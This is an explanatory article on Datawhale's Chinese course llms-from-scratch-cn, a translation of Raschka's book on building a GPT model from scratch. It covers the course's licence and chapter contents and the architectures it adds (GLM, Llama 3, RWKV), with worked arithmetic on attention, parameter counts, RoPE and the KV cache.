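# llms-from-scratch-cn: Datawhale's Chinese version of Sebastian Raschka's "Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)"

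## What is llms-from-scratch-cn, and where did it come from?

llms-from-scratch-cn is a free Chinese-language course on building a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by writing its code piece by piece. Its home is GitHub, the website where programmers publish and jointly edit code, and it takes the form of a repository, a project folder that keeps a record of every change. Volunteers from Datawhale, a Chinese learning community, made it for readers who can program in Python and want to know how such a model works inside. Its core is a translation of the code and notes that Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning engineer, wrote to accompany his book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*. To this the volunteers added material on three further families of model, GLM, Llama 3 and RWKV.

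The original repository is Raschka's rasbt/LLMs-from-scratch, and datawhalechina/llms-from-scratch-cn is Datawhale's version. A third project, LLMs-from-scratch-CN, has the same name as Datawhale's except for capitalization. SourcePulse's *LLMs-from-scratch-CN* shows that it is a separate Chinese translation of the same material, by a group named MLNLP-World.

### The basic terms

A language model predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number. The model then takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

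The model's predictions depend on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining sets these weights by feeding the model long stretches of ordinary text and checking, at each position, the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The text needs no labels because it already contains the next token.

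Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as messages marked as spam or not spam, or instructions paired with good answers. A model's architecture is the arrangement of layers and operations that use its weights. In the GPT family, which Raschka's book teaches, the central operation is attention, which weighs earlier tokens to compute the representation of the current one.

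Both repositories consist mainly of Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that alternate explanation with short blocks of code. The reader can run a block and see the result directly beneath it. A GitHub star is a user's bookmark of a repository, and people often treat the number of stars as a rough measure of popularity. A fork is a user's own copy of a repository, which the user can edit without changing the original.

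### Raschka's book and the original repository

Manning Publications released the 368-page book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* (Raschka, 2024) in September 2024. Readers code a base model without any existing language-model library, then turn it into a text classifier and later into a chatbot that follows instructions. They need intermediate Python and some knowledge of machine learning. Raschka had worked as a senior engineer at Lightning AI and taught statistics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

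The finished model is deliberately small. Raschka's publisher, Manning, compares it on the book's page to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and says GPT-3 is beyond the book's scope because of the computing power and data it would take. The page says the model will run on any modern laptop, but that a GPU (a processor that does many calculations in parallel) is "highly recommended" for training. According to the original repository, Raschka designed the main chapters' code to finish in reasonable time on a conventional laptop, and it uses a GPU automatically if there is one. He also included code to load the weights of larger, pretrained models. A reader can therefore pretrain a small model at home to see how the process works, then fine-tune a better one without paying for its pretraining.

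Raschka opened the original repository on 23 July 2023, more than a year before the book came out, according to *rasbt/LLMs-from-scratch* on Ecosyste.ms, a public index that copies repository data from GitHub and similar sites. Each chapter with code has a folder containing the main notebook, a condensed summary of the code and solutions to the exercises. Bonus folders cover subjects that the book leaves out. By late October 2024, 28 people had made 647 commits, or recorded changes, and one of them, presumably Raschka, had made 547. In *LLMs From Scratch Reaches 100,000 GitHub Stars*, Raschka announced that he would keep adding new attention variants and architectures.

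Raschka doesn't accept contributions that extend the main chapters' code, because his repository has to match the printed book. Anyone who wanted to add a chapter to the course itself, rather than a bonus folder beside it, needed their own repository.

### Datawhale

Datawhale dates from 2018 and describes itself on its GitHub page as an open-source organisation focused on AI. Its motto there is "for the learner", and the Chinese text adds a phrase about growing together with learners. It publishes more than 200 repositories of courses and related material, and a committee oversees its open-source projects. Some of its best-known work builds on other people's teaching. The *Pumpkin Book* explains the formulas in a standard Chinese machine-learning textbook that students call the *Watermelon Book*, and *llm-cookbook* is a Chinese version of Andrew Ng's courses on large language models. A Chinese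 edition of Raschka's notebooks was a natural next project.

### A translation of an unfinished book

Datawhale created its repository on 28 February 2024, according to the GitHub timestamp in Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The volunteers therefore began more than six months before the finished book came out on 12 September 2024, the release date in the original repository's citation file. At the time, Manning was selling an early-access edition, to which Raschka added chapters as he completed them.

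A May 2024 copy of the front page of the original GitHub repository, *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*, shows roughly what Datawhale's volunteers had to work with. Code was available for chapters 2 to 6, which run from preparing text to fine-tuning a classifier, and for three of the five appendices: an introduction to PyTorch, additions to the training loop, and a more efficient method of fine-tuning called LoRA. Chapter 7 was an empty row with the date "Q2 2024". Its title was then "Finetuning with Human Feedback" but became "Finetuning to Follow Instructions" in the finished book, so the plan for the chapter changed as well as its date. Raschka's suggested citation was still marked "Work in progress". Datawhale had started nearly three months earlier, in February, when the volunteers had at most this much material and probably less.

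In a discussion on GitHub, a reader told Raschka that people in certain countries could not buy the early-access edition and that Manning had heavily encrypted the trial pages, and asked him to make the book open source. Raschka replied that his contract with Manning did not allow him to open-source any of the book's contents, but he believed Manning would work with partners on translations once the book was finished. Datawhale did not wait for those translations, and neither did a user named Intelligence-Manifesto, who told Raschka in *Offering Chinese Translation 我提供了一个中文翻译* about a Chinese translation of most chapters with extra comments. Raschka thanked the user for sharing it. The same account name has opened issues (problem reports or questions) on the Datawhale version, but that alone does not show that either translation drew on the other.

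### What the project offers, in its own description

In its one-line description on GitHub, Datawhale promises that a reader who knows only basic Python can build a large language model from zero, then build GLM4, Llama3 and RWKV6 step by step to understand the principles of large models in depth. The part about specific models must have been added after the repository began, since Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024. The project seems to have started as a translation and expanded within its first months.

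Datawhale's description asks for "only Python basics", but other sources describe the prerequisites differently. SourcePulse's *llms-from-scratch-cn*, a summary page on a site that catalogues open-source projects, lists basic knowledge of PyTorch as sufficient preparation. Both repositories build their models in PyTorch, a Python library that handles large tables of numbers and works out how each weight should change in training. For the original, Raschka's text in PyPI's *Implement a ChatGPT-like LLM in PyTorch from scratch, step by step* asks for a strong foundation in Python. It treats PyTorch as useful but not required, and he offers an appendix that introduces it. These descriptions are compatible if "Python basics" means that a reader can start without PyTorch and learn it along the way. A reader who has never worked with matrices or trained a model should probably expect a harder time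 than Datawhale's description suggests.

The translated material includes notebooks with full explanations around the code, in the folder "Translated_Book", and shorter notebooks for readers who want to start with the code, in the folder "Codes". SourcePulse also mentions exercises with solutions. Raschka similarly pairs most of his main notebooks with a condensed summary file. The course uses common, free software. Its listed dependencies include JupyterLab for opening the notebooks, PyTorch for the models, and tiktoken, OpenAI's library for splitting text into tokens.

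### The licence

Sources give different licences for the Datawhale version. SourcePulse lists it under Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0), while SourceForge's listing, *llms-from-scratch-cn* (2026), gives the MIT License. GitHub's metadata, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms, gives the licence only as "other" and names a licence file, LICENSE.txt.

The difference matters a great deal to a company that wants to sell a course based on the notebooks, but hardly at all to a student who just wants to read and run them. CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 lets people copy, translate and adapt the material if they credit its makers, make no commercial use of it and share their adaptations under the same terms. Molnar's own book carries this licence, and he explains in *Interested in translating the book?* that others may translate it and put it online with his name on it, but may not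 sell it. The MIT License lets people use, modify, publish, sublicense and sell copies, as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay attached. Ballo, Ballo and James (2022), in *License*, use its standard text for the code in their programming book.

The licence is much more likely to be CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 than MIT. GitHub's software labels a licence "other" when it finds a licence file but can't match it to a list of well-known licences. The label is evidence against MIT, because the MIT text is short, standard and on the list. The software does recognise licences elsewhere in Datawhale's work. Ecosyste.ms records *self-llm*, another Datawhale course, as "apache-2.0". On GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, one Datawhale project is labelled MIT, while most of the courses shown beside it have "NOASSERTION", the machine-readable equivalent of "other". The non-commercial Creative Commons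 licences are not on GitHub's list, so a repository under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 would be labelled "other". SourcePulse's summary also gives the licence's full name, version and restrictions, while SourceForge's listing gives only a label.

This is not certain, because the original repository also has a LICENSE.txt that GitHub labels "other". The volunteers may have copied Raschka's file unchanged and stated the Creative Commons terms only in their introduction. Raschka's licence is in substance Apache 2.0, which is the licence given in his citation file, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms' *rasbt-llm-from-scratch* from a user's copy of the repository. Apache 2.0 allows roughly what the MIT License does, including commercial use. It also lets people who modify a work license their changes on different terms, as the licence text in AMD's *ROCm-LLMExt license* sets out. Datawhale could therefore lawfully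 place its own changes to Raschka's code under a non-commercial licence, provided it kept his notices. None of the three listings reproduces Datawhale's LICENSE.txt, so anyone planning commercial use would need to check the file itself. Someone who needs only the GPT code can avoid the question by taking it from the original repository.

Raschka could put his code under an open licence, but he says his contract with Manning kept him from doing the same with the book's contents. Datawhale can license its volunteers' work and pass on what Raschka's licence allows. If "Translated_Book" contains passages from the book itself, and not only the notes in Raschka's public notebooks, no Creative Commons or MIT notice from Datawhale could give readers rights to those passages that Manning had not granted.

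## What did Datawhale translate, and what did it leave unfinished?

Datawhale translated Raschka's course up to a working, pretrained GPT model. SourcePulse's summary lists notebooks on text processing, attention, the GPT model and pretraining, which chapters 2 to 5 cover; chapter 1 has no code. According to the same summary, the repository marked its chapters on fine-tuning and practical application as "upcoming". A learner who works through the finished chapters therefore has a program that can continue text, but no lessons on making it sort messages or follow instructions.

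A reader's notes on the Chinese print edition, Juejin's *《从零构建大模型》读书笔记*, cover the same four chapters with Raschka's code and its printed results, and give a good picture of what the learner builds.

### Chapter 2: from text to tokens and embeddings

The training text is "The Verdict", a short story by Edith Wharton. The learner first splits it into tokens with OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer. The tokenizer's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which OpenAI built by byte pair encoding, a method that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair. The tokenizer splits words outside this vocabulary into pieces that are in it. In Juejin's notes, the nonsense word "Akwirw" becomes "Ak", "w", "ir" and "w". The story is 5,145 tokens long.

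The learner then writes a data loader, code that cuts the token sequence into fixed-length windows and pairs each window with the one that starts one token later. If the input is "Your journey starts", the target is "journey starts with", so the correct answer at each position is the token that follows it.

A token's number is only a label (token 300 isn't twice token 150), so the model can't usefully calculate with it. An embedding layer has a table with one row of weights per token, and the model uses that row, called the token's embedding, in place of the label. A second table has one row per position in the window, and the model adds the position's row to the token's row. Otherwise a word would enter the model as the same numbers at the start of a sentence and at the end. Training adjusts both tables along with the model's other weights.

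### Chapter 3: causal multi-head attention

A token's embedding contains no information about the words around it. Attention adds this by giving each token a weighted mixture of information from itself and the tokens before it. Raschka has the learner build attention in stages, starting with a version that has no trainable weights.

In the full version, the model multiplies each token's embedding by three weight matrices to get three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply the numbers pairwise and add up) measures how strongly the first token should draw on the second. The values are the material that goes into the mixture. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

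softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + M) V

d_k is the length of a key. Dot products tend to grow with that length, and very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one token and make the gradients tiny, so the model divides the scores by √d_k. The causal mask M is 0 where a token may draw on another and −∞ where the other token comes later in the text. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by the row's total, which gives nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Because *e*^−∞ is 0, later tokens get no weight.

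Take the three tokens "Your", "journey" and "starts", with made-up vectors of length 2:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| journey | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| starts | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The query of "starts" has dot products of 2, 0 and 2 with the three keys. Dividing by √2 gives 1.414, 0 and 1.414. Raising *e* to these powers gives 4.113, 1 and 4.113, which add up to about 9.23, so the weights are 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446. The output for "starts" is 0.446 × (1, 0) + 0.108 × (0, 2) + 0.446 × (1, 1), or about (0.89, 0.66). The other two rows work the same way, except that the mask removes some scores first:

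| Token | Dot products | After scaling and masking | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 1, 1, 2 | 0.707, −∞, −∞ | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| journey | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.707, −∞ | 0.330, 0.670, 0 | (0.33, 1.34) |
| starts | 2, 0, 2 | 1.414, 0, 1.414 | 0.446, 0.108, 0.446 | (0.89, 0.66) |

Without the mask, "journey" would put about 40% of its weight on "starts", the token that the model has to predict at that position. In training, the model could then copy the answer, which would make it useless for writing new text, where there is no next token to copy.

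A single set of attention weights can express only one pattern of which tokens draw on which. Multi-head attention therefore runs attention several times in parallel, each time with separate queries, keys and values, then joins the results and passes them through one more weight matrix. The GPT-2-sized model has 12 heads, each working with 64 of the model's 768 numbers per token, so √d_k is 8.

### Chapter 4: the GPT model and its parameters

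Chapter 4 puts attention inside a transformer block and stacks 12 of these blocks. Within a block, each token passes through attention and then through a small feed-forward network, which expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth non-linear function called GELU, and reduces them back to 768. Information moves between tokens only during attention, because the feed-forward network processes each token separately.

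Before each of the two steps, layer normalization rescales the numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. After each step, the block adds the step's input back to its output. This shortcut keeps the training signal from fading on its way back through many layers. A final normalization and an output layer follow the last block. The output layer turns each token's 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for every token that could come next.

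Raschka calls the configuration `GPT_CONFIG_124M`, yet the model it produces has about 163 million parameters, or trainable weights. The arithmetic explains the difference:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention | 12 × (4 × 768² + 768) | 28,320,768 |
| Feed-forward networks | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768) | 56,669,184 |
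| Normalization in the blocks | 12 × 4 × 768 | 36,864 |
| Final normalization | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total without the output layer | | 124,412,160 |
| Output layer | 768 × 50,257 | 38,597,376 |
| Total | | 163,009,536 |

The attention row includes four 768 × 768 matrices per block, one each for queries, keys, values and the final mixing. The final mixing also has 768 biases (constants added to the result). Both totals match those printed by Raschka's code in *Supplementary code for the Build a Large Language Model From Scratch book*.

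The output layer is the same size as the token embedding table because both hold 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens. OpenAI used one table for both in GPT-2, a technique called weight tying, and so counted it once, while Raschka's model has two separate tables. Thomas (2026), a programmer who built a GPT-2 model in another library, was surprised to find that the embedding table and output layer together had 77 million parameters, almost half of the finished model.

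Raschka keeps them apart because, in his experience, weight tying makes the model worse, even though it saves parameters. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g* (Thomas, 2026) reports this warning from the book.

Two other figures for the same model can confuse a learner who checks the sum. OpenAI first reported 117 million parameters but, according to Raschka's chapter 4 notebook, later corrected the figure to 124 million. Thomas's *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives 124,439,808, which is 27,648 more than the table's tied total because GPT-2 has biases on its queries, keys and values (12 × 3 × 768) that Raschka's default configuration leaves out.

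### Chapter 5: pretraining and its loss

Before training, the model produces gibberish. In Juejin's notes, it continues "Every effort moves you" with a string of fragments that begins with "rentingetic" and includes an Arabic letter. Chapter 5 adds the training loop, which adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss.

This loss is the pretraining penalty of −log *p*, averaged over all positions. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If the second token comes next, the loss is −ln 0.237, or about 1.44. The probabilities of the other three tokens affect the loss only indirectly, because all four must add up to 1. The gradient for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct, which gives 0.644, −0.763, 0.087 and 0.032. Each training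 step moves against the gradient, so this one would raise the second score and lower the others, the first one most.

A model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8. In the training run in Juejin's notes, the loss was a little lower, at 9.78, after the first update. The author used a MacBook Pro and windows of 256 tokens instead of 1,024, trained on 90% of the story ten times over, and held out the remaining 10% for validation.

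| Point in the run | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| First update | 9.781 | 9.933 |
| Late in round 2 | 5.961 | 6.616 |
| Early in round 7 | 2.104 | 6.134 |
| Round 10 | 0.391 | 6.452 |

By the end, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 68% on the training text (*e* to the power of −0.391) and less than 0.2% on the validation text. It has largely memorised the story, because it has more than 160 million parameters and each round of training covers about 4,600 tokens. Its sample sentences go from rows of commas in the first round to fluent prose like Wharton's in the last, including the phrase "silver of an exquisitely appointed luncheon-table". The run is still useful for teaching, because the learner can watch the loss fall and then see overfitting set in. According to Raschka's study guide, the code for loading pretrained weights also belongs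 to this chapter.

### The chapters marked "upcoming"

Two chapters of the book follow pretraining. In chapter 6, the learner turns the model into a spam filter using a public collection of text messages. *用 pytorch 从零开始创建大语言模型(六)*, a reader's walkthrough of the chapter, downloads this collection in its first steps. The main change to the model is small. A new output layer produces two scores, spam and not spam, instead of 50,257, which reduces the layer from 38.6 million parameters to 1,538.

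The classifier takes its answer from the last token because the causal mask lets only that token draw on the whole message. The first token can draw only on itself. Raschka's chapter 6 folder on GitHub has an optional experiment that compares training on the last token with training on the first, and another that compares the model with other kinds of model on 50,000 film reviews.

Chapter 7 teaches the model to follow instructions. A pretrained model given a question may well continue with more questions, because a text could plausibly go on that way. The chapter addresses this by fine-tuning the model on examples in which an answer follows a request. Raschka made 1,100 such pairs for the book, in a file of only 204 KB according to *【阅读记录-章节7】Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*, another reader's notes. The loss is still next-token cross-entropy, but the text now has a fixed layout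 that marks where the instruction ends and the response begins. Without this chapter, a learner misses the step that makes a text predictor behave like a chatbot.

Datawhale may have added some of this material after SourcePulse wrote its summary, judging by the software libraries that Ecosyste.ms found in the repository. One group consists of openai, scikit-learn and tqdm, and another of openai and tqdm. The tqdm library is weak evidence because it only draws progress bars, and Raschka also uses it in chapter 5. The openai library sends requests to OpenAI's models over the internet, which nothing in chapters 2 to 5 requires. Raschka's optional folders for chapter 7, however, contain tools for preparing instruction data and for having a stronger model grade the answers. A further group, scikit-learn and transformers, would suit the film-review comparison in chapter 6.

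So the repository probably contains at least some code from chapters 6 and 7. That doesn't mean the chapters have been translated, since a volunteer can copy a folder of Raschka's code in a minute, while translating a chapter's explanations takes days. SourceForge's listing, registered in March 2026, describes the course as far as pretraining and doesn't mention fine-tuning. The repository received only three commits in the year before November 2026, though one commit is enough to add a whole chapter. Most likely, it has part of the code for the two chapters but not the Chinese explanations. A learner can check this by opening the "Translated_Book" folder.

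"Practical application" is harder to match to a chapter in the book. The contents list in East Carolina University's library catalogue has no chapter with that title, and the appendices come right after the chapter on fine-tuning for instructions. The volunteers may have taken the title from an earlier plan for the book, or meant to write the chapter themselves.

### Other Chinese versions

MLNLP-World's LLMs-from-scratch-CN covers more of the book than Datawhale's version. SourcePulse describes Markdown notes and notebooks with detailed Chinese comments that run from text processing through both kinds of fine-tuning. The MLNLP-World translators had an advantage because they seem to have started in 2025 or later, after the book was published. They keep strictly to the original and reject changes to the core code, so their version has no equivalent of Datawhale's chapters on other models.

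Individual readers have also made versions, including Intelligence-Manifesto's translation of most chapters. *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)GPT-4o翻译和代码每行中文注释Ch 1* is the first part of a GPT-4o translation that alternates English and Chinese paragraphs and adds a Chinese comment to every line of code. It may help someone who gets stuck on a particular line, but a beginner would have trouble noticing a mistranslated technical term.

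There is also a print edition in simplified Chinese, 《从零构建大模型》. The Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong, in its entry for the English original, lists it by title as a translation, along with a separate volume of exercise solutions and an edition in traditional characters. The entry gives no publisher, translator or date for any of the three. The print edition contains the book's full prose, which Raschka's public notebooks only summarise. It can be used with the original repository, as the person who wrote the Juejin notes did.

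The print edition, used with Raschka's code, is the best choice for the complete course in Chinese, and MLNLP-World's version is the best free one. Datawhale's version suits a reader who mainly wants to understand how a GPT model works and then compare it with other architectures. That reader can later work through chapters 6 and 7 in the original repository, where the explanations are in English.

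## Which architectures did Datawhale add, and how do they differ from GPT?

Datawhale's volunteers added notebooks on the GLM model family, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University; Meta's Llama 3; and RWKV, an open-source project. GLM and Llama 3 are transformers like GPT, but they replace most of its parts with newer ones. RWKV replaces attention over earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary of the text that it carries forward.

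The project's description, as Ecosyste.ms records it, names GLM4, Llama3 and RWKV6, while SourcePulse lists ChatGLM, Llama and RWKV versions 2 to 6. The two lists are compatible, because *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses that name for the whole family of chat models and counts GLM-4 as its newest generation. Zhipu first offered GLM-4 as an online service in January 2024, then released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-4-9B, in June. A notebook that builds GLM-4 therefore probably follows GLM-4-9B and dates from June 2024 or later. The volunteers may also have covered the previous generation, ChatGLM3, but neither list shows whether they did.

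### Llama 3: four replacements

The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and it represents each token with 4,096 numbers. According to Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3's architecture is close to Llama 2's, and most of the improvement came from better data and more training. But four parts of the architecture differ from the GPT model in Raschka's book.

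RMSNorm replaces layer normalization. It keeps the learned scale γ but doesn't subtract the mean or add a learned shift:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of xᵢ² + ε)

Here ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With γ at 1, RMSNorm turns (1, 3) into about (0.45, 1.34), while layer normalization would give (−1, 1). Zhang and Sennrich (2019) guessed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* that only the rescaling mattered. Their models performed about as well with RMSNorm as with layer normalization and ran in 7% to 64% less time.

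SwiGLU replaces the GELU feed-forward network. Leaving out biases, GPT computes GELU(xW₁)W₂. Llama 3 computes:

(Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

In SwiGLU, two matrices, W and V, expand the token in parallel, and one result scales the other before W₂ shrinks it back. Llama 3 8B expands each token to 14,336 numbers, so the three matrices take 176 million parameters per layer. GPT's fourfold expansion with two matrices would take 134 million at the same width. Noam Shazeer proposed SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and found that it improved results. Why it helps is still poorly understood, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

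Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, replaces the table of position embeddings. *Translution* (2025) credits it to RoFormer, a model by Su and colleagues. Nothing about position enters with the token. Instead, each attention layer splits every query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position *m*:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ cos mθ − x₂ sin mθ, x₁ sin mθ + x₂ cos mθ)

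The dot product of a rotated query at position *m* and a rotated key at position *n* depends on their positions only through the difference *m* − *n*, as the derivation in *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) shows. Suppose θ, the rotation per position, is 30° and a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation. At positions 3 and 1, they rotate by 90° and 30°, so they end up 60° apart and their dot product is 0.5. At positions 10 and 8, they rotate by 300° and 240°, and the dot product is 0.5 again.

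Llama 3 has 64 such pairs in each head, with a different θ for each. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest would need about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. This range of speeds helps the model separate both neighbouring tokens and distant parts of a long text. RoPE can compute an angle for any position, while GPT's table has no row for position 1,025. That alone doesn't make a model good at texts longer than those it trained on. To support longer texts, Meta also slowed the rotations by raising the base in the angle formula to 500,000.

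### Grouped-query attention and the KV cache

The last replacement changes multi-head attention. Each of Llama 3 8B's 32 heads still has its own queries, but four heads at a time share one set of keys and values. If the heads are numbered from 0, head *h* computes:

softmax(Q_h K_gᵀ / √128 + M) V_g, where g = ⌊h/4⌋

The main benefit comes when the model writes text. Every new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These never change, because the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the program can store them in what programmers call the KV cache. For each token, Llama 3 8B stores a key and a value in every layer, for eight heads of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number:

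2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

With separate keys and values for all 32 heads, the key-value cache would take 512 KiB per token. For a text of 8,192 tokens, it would take 4 GiB instead of 1 GiB, on top of the memory for the weights.

The sharing reduced quality only slightly in tests by Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (*GQA*, 2023). They took T5 XXL, a large Google model with ordinary multi-head attention, averaged the keys and values within each group of heads, and gave the model another 5% of its original pretraining.

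| Keys and values in T5 XXL | Average score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for every head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| Eight shared sets | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| One set for all heads | 46.6 | 0.24 |

Eight sets kept almost all of the quality and most of the speed. Meta also chose eight for all three sizes of Llama 3. But Ainslie and colleagues did not train a grouped model from scratch, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about Llama 3.

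### Did the Llama 3 notebook come from Nishant Aklecha?

In May 2024, a month after Meta released Llama 3, the Chinese article *手把手拆解:从零实现Llama3大模型(Python)* introduced readers to llama3-from-scratch, a new repository by the developer Nishant Aklecha. The code loads Meta's weights one matrix at a time instead of training a model. It runs a 17-token prompt about the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything through all 32 layers, and the model predicts "42" as the next token.

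Datawhale's notebook may well be adapted from Aklecha's code. Ecosyste.ms found a group of libraries in the repository consisting of blobfile, matplotlib, sentencepiece, tiktoken and torch. Aklecha's code imports matplotlib, tiktoken and torch, and tiktoken has relied on blobfile to read tokenizer files. But any notebook that loads Meta's tokenizer would need much the same libraries, and Aklecha's code doesn't use sentencepiece, so the match doesn't prove a connection. If the volunteers did adapt Aklecha's work, Aklecha deserves credit for that notebook, as Raschka does for the rest.

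In *从零实现 Llama3 模型*, another Chinese translation of this code, wdndev warns that the full model, about 15 GB, won't load on a computer with 16 GB of memory. wdndev therefore offers a file with only the first two layers, which needs 4 to 5 GB. The truncated model's predictions are wrong, but the learner can still follow every matrix operation. A Datawhale learner with an ordinary laptop would have the same problem if Datawhale's notebook loads the full 8B weights.

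### GLM: close to Llama, with a different past

A reader who understands Llama 3 already knows most of GLM-4. The differences are in the details:

| Part | GPT in Raschka's book | Llama 3 8B | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Feed-forward network | GELU, 4 × width | SwiGLU, 3.5 × width | SwiGLU, 10/3 × width |
| Position | Learned table | RoPE | RoPE in two dimensions |
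| Keys and values | One set per head | One set per four heads | Very few shared sets |
| Biases in the block | All except queries, keys and values | None | Only queries, keys and values |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | About 128,000 | About 150,000 |

GLM-4 has bias terms only in its query, key and value layers, whereas Raschka's default configuration omits them there and uses them in the attention output and feed-forward layers. Zeng and colleagues removed the other biases to speed up training, and noticed that the model then did slightly better on texts longer than those it was trained on.

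GLM-4's feed-forward width of 10/3 × *d*, where *d* is the model's width, suggests how few sets of keys and values it has. Ordinary attention has about 4*d*² parameters per layer, half of them in the key and value matrices. A SwiGLU network with a width of 8/3 × *d* has 8*d*², the same as GPT's feed-forward network. Widening it to 10/3 × *d* adds 2*d*², and Zeng and colleagues say they widened it to make up for the parameters removed by sharing keys and values. If they started from 8/3 × *d*, the key and value matrices must have shrunk to almost nothing. Llama 3's arrangement would have saved only 1.5*d*².

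The two-dimensional RoPE goes back to the family's first models. GPT learns to continue a text, but the original GLM learned to fill in blanks. Given "The cat ___ the mat", it would write "sat on", one token at a time. Each token in the answer has one position for the blank's place in the sentence and a second for the token's place within the blank. Two-dimensional RoPE therefore rotates some of the pairs in a query or key by the first position and the rest by the second.

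A chatbot that just continues a conversation needs only one position per token. In the code for GLM's later open models, the rotation covers half of each query and key and leaves the other half unchanged, a technique called partial rotary embedding. The unrotated half can match tokens by content regardless of distance.

### RWKV: a running summary in place of attention

RWKV is a recurrent neural network. It reads one token at a time and updates its state, a fixed-size set of numbers it uses to predict the next token. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because each step depended on the result of the previous one. RWKV's design lets a GPU do most of the computation for all the tokens of a training text at once.

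In the first version, from August 2021, each step still depended on all earlier inputs. Version 2 was the first with a recurrent state, according to the RWKV project's history of the architecture, which is probably why Datawhale's series starts there. Version 3 refined "token shift", in which each token's numbers are a learned mixture of its own and the previous token's. Version 4 made the calculation numerically stable, and Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, described it in the project's first paper. For each channel (one of the numbers that represent a token), it computes:

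wkv_t = (Σ e^(−(t−1−i)w + kᵢ) vᵢ + e^(u + k_t) v_t) / (Σ e^(−(t−1−i)w + kᵢ) + e^(u + k_t))

The sums run over all earlier tokens *i*. As in attention, the result is a weighted average of values, but there is no query. An earlier token's weight depends only on its own key and, through the decay rate *w*, its distance from the current token. The parameter *u* adjusts the current token's own weight. An earlier token therefore gets no extra weight for matching the current one. The current token only affects how much of the average passes through, using a gate called the receptance (the R in RWKV).

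In return, the program can discard the earlier tokens. Each step multiplies all the old weights by the same factor, e^−w, so a running numerator *a* and denominator *b* are enough:

a_t = e^−w a_(t−1) + e^(k_t) v_t  and  b_t = e^−w b_(t−1) + e^(k_t)

For example, suppose this factor is 0.5 in one channel, where all keys and *u* are 0. If the first token has the value 8 and the next three have 0, the weights at the fourth token are 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1, so the average is 2 / 2.75, or about 0.73. Twenty tokens later, the first token's weight is below one millionth. With a factor of 0.999, it would have lost only 2% over those twenty tokens. Training sets a separate factor for each channel, so some channels carry information over longer stretches than others.

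Version 5 replaces these running totals with a 64 × 64 matrix S for each head. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, give the update, in which *w* now stands for the decay factors themselves:

S_t = diag(w) S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t

The product k_tᵀ v_t is a table of every number in the key times every number in the value. Multiplying the receptance *r* by this table gives (r · k_t) v_t, the value scaled by how well *r* matches the key, so *r* now acts as a query. However, the model adds all the tables together in one matrix, and at most 64 keys of length 64 can be perpendicular to each other. In a longer text, a lookup for one key therefore also returns parts of other values.

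In version 6, the decay factors depend on the text. The model computes a new w_t at each step from the current and previous tokens:

S_t = diag(w_t) S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t

A value of 8 in the state could shrink only to 7.76 over three unimportant words, with a factor of 0.99 at each, then drop to 0.78 at a single token with a factor of 0.1, perhaps where a new topic begins. With fixed decay, a channel has to fade at the same rate in both cases.

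### Constant memory against exact recall

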